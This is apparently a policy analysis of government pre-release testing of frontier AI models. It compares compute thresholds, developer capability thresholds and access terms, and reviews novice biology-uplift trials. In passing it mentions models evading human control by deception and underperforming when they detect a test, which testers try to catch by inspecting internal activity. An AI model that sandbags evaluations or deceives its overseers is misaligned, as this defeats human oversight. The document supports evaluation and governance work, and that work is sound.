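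Part of the classified rule's scope has leaked. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would concentrate on American developers' top products and exempt cheaper models. If that is right, officials use a model's place in the market to decide whether to test it, and only then measure its ability. The exemption is reasonable as long as small models are poor hackers. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI company Tzafon, says in R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) that a small model can't yet find vulnerabilities on its own. Once that changes, the public might not know whether officials have updated the rule, because it is classified.

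The same flexibility worries lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, who observe that the government can widen or narrow the scope of its reviews without public notice. The NSA, which designates the models, has a reason to widen the scope, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones and can use a model that is good at hacking. In August a senior official said that the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A White House that wants fast releases has a reason to narrow the scope, and outsiders cannot tell which pressure is having more effect.

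Hickok accepts the usual case for classifying the benchmark, that publishing it would help attackers. Semafor's columnist offers a more modest defence, that the science of testing is so young that there is little to hide yet, and that the framework mainly gives the government a head start on what is coming. If he is right, secrecy is preventing the criticism that would improve an immature test.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a partial remedy that would not disclose secrets. Research centres that work under contract to the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would assess the testing standards, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. They would be less independent of the government, since they depend on the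 Defense Department, which includes the NSA, but a second set of experts could still find a badly designed test.

### Training compute

A compute threshold avoids most of this secrecy because a developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts. Training a standard language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of text in the training data). A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can check the developer's figure against records of chips and electricity.

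The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

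California's compute threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It became law through SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. De Mooy attributes it to SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 counts compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law doesn't require them to give the state a model to test.

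President Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), also used a threshold of 10^26, but set a lower one of 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA and protein sequences. These specialised models are far smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed practically all of them. Both figures were provisional, and the Commerce Secretary was to replace them with better technical conditions and keep those up to date.

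The 2023 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its capabilities and used compute to decide which companies had to report. To meet the definition, a model had to perform well at tasks that seriously threatened security, such as substantially helping non-experts to make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had tried to block users from the dangerous abilities. Companies' reports had to include the results of tests in biology, hacking and self-replication.

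The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second to report its existence and location. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations, so the government could have learned about the hardware before it learned about the model. All these requirements ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

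Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. De Mooy describes three ways in which a threshold fails:

- A developer can arrange its training to stay just below the line.
- Better training methods produce the same ability from less compute each year, so a fixed line gradually lets more capable models through.
- A developer can add abilities after the main training run, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), at a small fraction of the original cost.

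A compute threshold also covers very large models that write well but are useless to an attacker, and it doesn't indicate which field an official should test. De Mooy concludes that compute should be used as an easy first screen for choosing which models to examine properly. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill before Congress when she wrote in August 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 but adds independent audits and security testing.

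### The developers' own thresholds

Developers have written the most precise public definitions of dangerous capability. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and by 2026 it was 29 pages long (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities*, 2026). The framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, for each field it tracks. A model reaches High in hacking if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers.

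OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates the definition of Critical in hacking. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets.

In biology, the framework's 2025 version rates a model High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering of a dangerous agent through connected laboratory equipment without human intervention.

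Anthropic draws a similar line between known and new weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers models that can significantly help more expert groups with new weapons, whose damage could go far beyond past catastrophes. The two companies' scales roughly correspond in biology, but a government shouldn't treat them as interchangeable, because each company chooses its own tests and decides how much help counts as significant.

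When a model crosses one of these thresholds, the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards but not government access. An access agreement can use the same threshold as its trigger. This is practical because the definition is public, the company's staff already test for the capability, and they will usually notice a new ability before anyone else does.

The weakness of relying on a company's own threshold is that the company picks the tests and judges the results, and it loses money if a high rating delays a product. It can also change the threshold. On 18 August 2026, while assessing its most capable model, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Its stated aim was to extend safeguards across training as well as release, which is stricter, but nothing prevents a later revision from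 being looser. An agreement that refers to a company's threshold should therefore attach a dated copy of it, and should include its own definition for developers that have never published a threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was assessing GPT-6 Astra, which became the first model it rated Critical. Its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High in hacking. On 7 August, after a few days of new test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

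OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the capability, and spent the 25 days between the two announcements finding out whether the model had it. An agreement that requires a firm finding would give a government access nearly a month later than one triggered by "cannot rule out". Under a framework that gives governments a head start of up to 30 days, that delay would use up most of it.

OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the training data had included some of the answers, so it also tested Astra on 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, with much less output, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.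 In assessments led by experts, it built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. The published ExploitBench comparison shows Astra with the access that OpenAI gives to security defenders, rather than in its default public configuration, which is the right choice for measuring what a model can do.

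This is strong evidence of a serious ability, but it is narrower than the definition. The announcement describes successes against one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to many critical systems, and it doesn't describe a complete attack planned from a general goal. OpenAI also used private benchmarks, so its full evidence may well meet the definition. Critics could say that OpenAI rated Astra too high based on what it published. Some people will also think that a frightening label helps to sell a product, since Mythos Preview raised similar suspicions of marketing. But OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release at considerable cost, which counts against that suspicion.

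The more important problem in the same announcement is that OpenAI both assessed Astra's danger as Critical and decided that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes the resulting public version, which has restricted hacking abilities and safeguards that may interrupt legitimate work.

Outsiders can make all these objections because OpenAI published the threshold, the rating and some of the results. They can't make any of them about the government's threshold, although it was also in force on paper for the same model. OpenAI had promised in August to work with government agencies on testing Astra, but in its September announcement it did not say whether the NSA director had designated the model as a covered frontier model. Astra would be an obvious candidate under any sensible cyber threshold, but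 outsiders can only guess that it was designated, and a decision against designation would be equally hard to discover.

### A list of risks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, names four risks that a developer must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. The developer must also look for serious risks that aren't on the list.

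The list determines what a developer must examine in a model that is already covered. A model is covered if its developer has signed the code and the model poses systemic risk under the AI Act, usually because it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer defines the levels of risk it considers acceptable, carries out the assessment and reports to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act.

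A company therefore knows from the start which fields it will have to test, but the code lets each developer decide how much ability is too much, so two signatories could test the same biological skill and set different limits. A developer can also refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The list's breadth is an advantage because developers must address biology and loss of control even for a model known only for hacking. An official relying on the American order's single capability would have had no reason to ask about either.

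### One model under every rule

Suppose a developer finishes a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly on text and computer code. The model is strong in biology. It gives a science graduate enough accurate help to overcome the main obstacles to producing a known pathogen, though it can't design a new one. Its hacking ability is moderate. It solves many individual hacking exercises but can't attack a well-defended system by itself.

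| Rule | Is the model covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Almost certainly not | The test measures only hacking |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Compute is three times the limit |
| California's SB 53, 10^26 FLOP | No | Compute is 30% of the limit |
| 2023 US order (revoked) | No | Below 10^26, and the 10^23 limit needed mostly biological sequence data |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Yes, at High in biology | It helps novices with a known threat |
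| Anthropic's thresholds | Yes, at CB-1 | The weapon is known, so CB-2 does not apply |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the developer has signed | Compute brings it in, and biology is on the list |

The American rules do not cover the model in the field where it is most dangerous. The US government could still examine it under one of CAISI's general agreements, but only if the developer has signed one. OpenAI's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, comes close to this case. According to R&D World, OpenAI announced the model in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of biosecurity concerns.

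Small changes to the model would reverse several of the answers. If the developer had trained it mainly on DNA and protein sequences, the 2023 order would have covered it, because its compute would have been 300 times the limit for such models. If better methods had produced the same skill in biology from 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the European presumption would no longer apply, and the code's list would apply only if the Commission heard about the model and designated it. Otherwise, only the developer's own thresholds would cover the model, if the developer had set any.

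Suppose the developer releases the original model and later uses another 10^24 FLOP to train it to hack. Total training compute rises to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which crosses no new compute threshold anywhere. The model might exceed the NSA's capability threshold, but the director would find out only if somebody ran the test again.

An agreement could cover all these versions by using each rule for a limited purpose. A developer would have to tell the government that a model exists once its training compute passed a low threshold, which would be much lower for models trained on biological data. A short public list of fields would determine what to test, and access would begin when either the developer or the government's testers could not rule out a defined capability in at least one of those fields. The developer would have to repeat the tests after any substantial further training. The government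 could keep its test questions classified, provided that it gave the developer a written result and the reasons for it. De Mooy recommends a similar combination and adds that officials need the authority to update the criteria as the technology changes. A developer would reasonably ask for notice of each update, since it could not otherwise tell whether its model was covered.

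## Setting the terms of access

Once a rule has brought a model under an agreement, the parties still have to decide how long officials may have the model, which version they receive, whose servers run it, who may use it, how to protect each side's secrets, and who else gets the model before the public does. Executive Order 14409 sets some of these terms for American negotiators and leaves the rest to a framework that the White House completed by August 2026 and was still withholding in early November.

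### The wording of the June order

Section 3(b), as the Federal Register prints it, tells officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Through the framework a developer would be able to:

- ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to covered frontier models for at most 30 days before their planned release to "other trusted partners", subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure;
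- work with the government to select the trusted partners that will have early access, so as to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Much of the press described the period as 30 days before public release, including Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* and CBS News in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Under the order, the days are counted back from release to trusted partners, which can come before public release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, reached selected partners in late June and the public on 9 July. With a similar gap of about two weeks, the government could first see a model about 44 days before the public does.

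The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner and the first to get access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the provision as an exclusive preview for the US government. The provision doesn't cover a developer that skips the partner stage and releases its model straight to the public, so an agreement should set a date for that case too. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model two days before the partners get it still complies.

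Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 to require licences, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, they used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market temporarily.

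That episode is the main reason critics doubt that the system is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is cited in an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai by Gao (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. She calls it a system of soft compliance, in which a company can't really refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. The critics are right that officials can hurt a company that displeases them. But the June dispute was about a suspected flaw in the safeguards, and Fable 5 was already on sale, so it isn't evidence that the government punishes developers for declining a test.

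### How long the government has the model

The White House first considered a 90-day review before settling on 30 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Some in the industry wanted only 14 days. On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on the draft order, and the president was expected to sign it within days, according to The Information, as relayed in Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Trump called off the first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reports. The version he signed on 2 June is much closer to what the industry wanted than to the 90-day draft.

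Developers object to a long review because a leading model doesn't lead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that between February 2024 and June 2026 a model stayed at the top of its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks, or 49 days. Suppose a developer with such a lead waits for the whole review while its rivals release their models on schedule:

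| Review period | Share of a 49-day lead | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 35 days |
| 30 days | 61% | 19 days |
| 90 days | 184% | None, since a rival overtakes the model 41 days before its release |

On these assumptions, a typical leading model would lose its entire time at the top to a 90-day review. But the assumptions are pessimistic. Developers usually still have work to do on safeguards, documentation and server capacity, and any they do during the review reduces the delay it adds. If every leading developer waits equally long, they keep their order, although customers get each model later. First place on an index is also an imperfect measure of revenue, because few customers change supplier the week a rival scores higher.

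Other omissions make the developer's loss look too small. Half of the leading models had a lead shorter than the seven-week median, and a developer that also waits through a partner stage loses those days. The table also leaves out the benefits of the review, which no comparison with the developer's lead would show. If testers find a flaw in a widely used operating system and its maker fixes it in time, millions of people who are not party to the agreement benefit.

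Based on these figures, a developer would probably find it hard to accept a fixed 90 days unless its rivals faced the same wait. Thirty days is easier to defend if testers can use all of them. If they spend the first week waiting for working accounts, they lose almost a quarter of the period. An agreement can therefore start counting the days when testers can use the model, pause the count when the model is unavailable, and allow an extension only for a specific finding that the government puts in writing.

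### Which version of the model

Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and an early checkpoint's abilities can differ a good deal from the final product's. Officials told companies in August that they wanted versions as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Results from testing a late version apply to what customers will use, but by then the developer has scheduled its launch and has little time to fix anything, and its own staff may have been using the model for months. Testing an early version gives earlier warning, but the results may soon be out of date.

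An early test and a later full review can be combined with little extra effort. The order already allows a developer to ask about a model under development, and a short test at that point would help the government see what to prepare for. The full review could then use the near-final version, and the developer would report any later changes.

The parties also have to agree on the level of access. Through the public interface, testers can see how the product behaves and try to get around its safeguards, as a criminal would. But when the model refuses a request, they learn little about whether it could have carried it out, and they may not be testing the right model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its safeguards sent some high-risk questions on hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).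 A tester who put those questions to the public version could have recorded Opus 4.8's ability as Fable 5's.

A reduced-safeguard version solves that problem because testers can measure how far the model itself gets with a dangerous task. The result still depends on their skill with prompts and tools, so failure is weaker evidence than success. Testing this version also doesn't show whether the public version's safeguards work, so a government that wants to judge the release needs both versions. A request for a launch-ready model, taken literally, would cover only the version with safeguards on.

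Testers who have the weights can retrain the model to find out how hard it would be for a thief to remove its safeguards, or whether a little extra training on a specialised subject would produce a new ability. They can also record the model's internal activity while it runs, which may help show whether it is underperforming because it has detected a test. However, researchers can interpret only part of that activity, and testers can't tell from the weights what data the developer used or how the finished product will behave with its filters in place.

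| Access | What testers can learn | What they cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves and how well its safeguards resist misuse | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Reduced-safeguard version | How well the model performs dangerous tasks with good prompts and tools | Whether the public safeguards work, or what retraining would add |
| Weights | What the model can do after retraining, how easily the safeguards come off, and something of its inner workings | What data the developer used, or how the filtered product behaves |

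Each step down the table gives testers better evidence and puts more of the developer's property at risk. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a RUSI-hosted paper on closed models, includes an Access–Risk Matrix that negotiators can use to weigh this trade-off. The paper draws on a series of expert workshops and also proposes ways to reduce the risks. For most questions about hacking, a version with reduced safeguards is enough, because testers mainly need to know whether the model can complete an attack. A government has a stronger case for access to the weights when it fears the model will be stolen, because a thief could retrain it.

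### On whose servers

The developer can run a reduced-safeguard version on its own servers and let testers connect remotely. This is quick to arrange, keeps the weights inside the company, and lets its engineers fix faults. But the company could read the officials' questions, and officials have to trust that the model they are given access to is the one the company intends to release.

Running the model on a classified government network keeps the government's questions private but requires giving the government the weights. The government also needs enough specialised chips to run a frontier model, and engineers who can configure it properly, since a badly configured copy will look less capable than it is.

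A middle option is a sealed environment, for example in a secure data centre run by a third company. The developer installs the model there, the testers work without the developer seeing their questions, and neither side can copy the weights without the other. The environment takes longer to build, so it suits a standing agreement better than a review at short notice. At any site, tests of models that can act on their own need barriers against contact with outside systems.

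The framework reportedly requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model. Axios, which obtained those terms from people briefed on them, doesn't say whether the storage belongs to the government or the developer. A log of names and times would help both of them trace a leak, but a log of every question would reveal the government's concerns, so an agreement should specify who keeps each kind of log.

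### Who may use the model, and for what

Axios also reports that employees "would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but doesn't say whose employees. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean the developer's own staff. She points out that many proposals for governing AI have overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. An unreleased OpenAI model had been involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. If she is right, the rule addresses a real danger but has a serious drawback, because engineers who can't use the model can't improve its safeguards. If the rule applies to government employees, it is an ordinary precaution. A developer should get written clarification of whose access is limited before it signs.

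On the government's side, officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. This brings in more expertise and makes it harder for one agency to suppress a result. But it also gives more people access to the model and leaves no obvious person to contact when something goes wrong. Gao reported in August that the White House had put nobody in sole charge and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross shared the lead with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries.

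Cairncross had left his post by late November. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, is to succeed him. Any company that had relied on a spoken understanding with Cairncross would have to negotiate again. An agreement lasts better if it names an office, lists the agencies that may take part, and requires the developer's consent before another agency joins.

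The order's list of protections includes limits on use, which matter because some of the agencies involved would like to do more than test the model. The narrowest limit would allow only evaluation, but that would waste part of the head start, since an agency could use the same weeks to search its own software for flaws. A looser limit could allow testing and defensive work on government systems but exclude operations against anyone else's systems. The government may refuse to promise this, but a developer that asks will know the answer before it delivers the model.

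### How to protect each side's secrets

A developer wants to protect its weights, training methods, launch plans and customer lists, while a government wants to protect its tests, its knowledge of threats and any unpatched software flaws. Both can use the usual methods, such as background checks, access only for people who need it, and deletion of the copy when the access period ends. The developer has a harder problem if the protection fails, because Section 5(c) of the order states that the order creates no right anyone can enforce against the United States. A company whose weights leaked from a government network would need a signed agreement or another law to claim compensation.

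Documents that developers give the government also need protection, because the public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential commercial information, and the government has used that exemption to withhold records based on developers' customer lists. A developer can make withholding easier by marking documents as confidential when it submits them.

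The nondisclosure clause also determines whether anyone outside the agreement learns the result. CBS News noted in September that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. A developer has good reason to keep an unrepaired flaw or a trade secret out of a published report, but much weaker reason to suppress the finding that its model is dangerous. The agreement could give the company two weeks to point out errors and request specific deletions, and leave the final decision on publication to the testing body. Developers may resist, but a favourable report is more valuable to them if the public knows that the testing body was free to publish an unfavourable one.

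### Trusted partners

Early access to a restricted model gives security companies a commercial advantage as well as a head start on repairs. According to a June Axios article, competition in cybersecurity, which used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, now also depends on access to models.

Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing the recipients themselves. Anthropic, for example, offered users of its restricted Mythos Preview programme an upgrade to Mythos 5. A developer knows its customers and can act quickly, but it has an interest in favouring large accounts and may not know which small utility runs a vital control system. Officials are more likely to know that, and to know which applicants have links to a foreign intelligence service, but they may favour political friends. Under the order, developers and officials choose recipients together, so each side can correct the other's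 mistakes, but the order doesn't specify who decides when they disagree.

In practice the government seems to make the final decision on access. According to Gao, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises a list of withheld government records. The list includes 28 messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says the names derive from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office, so the developer apparently proposes its customers and the government clears them. The list also suggests that officials have treated at least one model as covered, though it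 doesn't identify the model.

Approving each partner individually makes sense for a handful, but for hundreds of hospitals and water utilities it would be slow, and each decision would be an opportunity for favouritism. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, objects that the executive branch is now choosing which customers get the technology without oversight from Congress or the public. An agreement could reduce the risk of favouritism by setting criteria in advance, such as operating critical infrastructure and being able to secure the model. Any organisation that met them would qualify unless officials gave a written reason for refusal within a few days. The government could publish the criteria but keep the partners' names secret, since attackers could use the list to choose whom to steal the model from.

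In August, it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the European Union declined to comment and that Britain did not reply. A developer that has promised an ally early access should make sure its American agreement permits that access.

### The framework of August 2026

Officials announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. They said little else, except that they were discussing the next steps with industry, including "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that those three had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported the day after the announcement that leading developers had not yet seen the details. Both reports can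 be true if the final version differed from the draft.

On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them that it would stay private. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people briefed at that meeting. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't define either of the last two terms. Read literally, "national security risks" could include biological risks, which the order's cyber threshold leaves out. A developer would have to ask officials whether they apply the framework's definition or the order's.

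The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly places no restrictions on them after release. Nolan reports opposite complaints about this exclusion. Some people say it spares companies trying to catch up, as well as the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government appears to have approved them. A test before release would also be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights or restore safeguards that users remove.

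The framework was still unpublished in September, but CBS News reported that at least one company had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", but he did not describe the findings.

Most of what has emerged since came from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that the government first produced 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The government still declined to produce the key documents on 30 October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

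The refusal showed that the framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Altogether the government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, and said it could not release any part of them separately. When Bot Mutiny reported this on 6 November, it had found no court ruling on the refusal.

### Secrecy or publication

The government mainly argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cites protects only properly classified information. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and in August a White House official appeared to treat the framework as unclassified, telling Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may contain some classified passages. The government also relies on the confidentiality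 of presidential advice and, for the partner records, of commercial information.

Some of this secrecy is justified, and not only for the benchmark. Attackers could also use unrepaired flaws and the partners' names, and developers would stop sharing customer lists that were likely to become public. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the rules of the process, such as how many days a review lasts, who may use the model, or what happens when officials and a developer disagree about a partner. Like De Mooy, Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues for publishing the criteria and keeping only sensitive test details secret. It argues that an evaluation exists to give people a second opinion on a developer's claims, and that they can't trust it if they aren't allowed to see its standards.

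Secrecy also undermines the government's aim of getting companies to join. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies outside the briefing won't volunteer because they know too little about the terms. Those companies' models are probably less capable today, but one of them could be the next to show unexpected hacking ability.

Officials therefore have better reason to publish most of the framework than to withhold all of it. The test material has its own classified process under section 3(a), so they could publish the seven pages, with any sensitive passages removed, and keep the benchmark secret. A developer can set out the same terms in its own agreement without waiting for officials, and ask for the right to publish those terms or at least to say, as Altman did, that a review took place.

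## Access for biological capabilities

Testers cannot safely test a biological weapon the way they test hacking, by letting a model attack a practice network and counting how often it gets in. They instead measure proxies, such as answers to hard questions or a beginner's progress with harmless laboratory work. They usually want to know the biological uplift, or how much better people do at a biological task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. An agreement that lets officials "test for uplift" without further detail leaves open whose performance they will measure, what they will compare it with, and who may see the results.

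### People, baseline and measure

Uplift for novices increases the number of people who could do harm, while uplift for experts could make new kinds of harm possible. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds concern uplift for people with basic training, and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns uplift for more expert groups. A government would therefore learn very little about CB-2 from a trial with students.

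*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, draws attention to hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that take on more ambitious experiments with AI's help. These groups could cause harm by accident, a danger that an agreement written only about attackers would not address.

The baseline matters as much as the choice of participants. Most studies compare a model with the internet alone, which shows the total effect of AI. A developer releasing a model will prefer to compare it with models already on sale, because that shows what the new model adds. This comparison is fair, but on its own it can hide a large cumulative change. If each of five successive models makes novices 1.2 times as successful as the one before, no single release looks alarming, yet novices using the fifth are about 2.5 times as successful as they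 were before the first. An agreement can avoid this problem by requiring both comparisons and keeping the internet baseline fixed.

The parties also need to specify which statistic they will use to measure how much a model helps. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but it has risen by only five percentage points, so negotiators can choose the figure that makes the effect look larger or smaller. Some researchers report a third figure, the odds ratio, which compares the number of successes per failure in each group and is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates.

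### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on hands-on work with help from large language models (LLMs). In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

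The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges, but they kept their training to refuse. The participants' versions therefore had fewer safeguards than the public product but more than a version with the refusal training also removed.

The participants worked in a real laboratory four hours a day for eight weeks, on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't choose a more favorable one later.

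Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

There were some signs that AI helped with individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group's successes came about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

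The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean AI has no effect, and lower values, which would mean it reduces success. Under the model, the probability that AI helps is about 85%.

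The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but far fewer did in both groups. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

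The models' errors and the participants' behaviour help explain the modest benefit. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching others. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, and the AI group trusted the models less as the weeks passed.

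### Biology on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of the same generation, but its participants worked in silico (on a computer) and never entered a laboratory. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with the internet alone. Another 47 with scientific training and some programming experience worked on longer design and coding problems, usually one each, either with AI or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

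AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes them as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The distinction would matter in an agreement. If the novices' accuracy had been 50% without AI, the same odds ratio would have meant about 81% with it, which is only 1.6 times as high.

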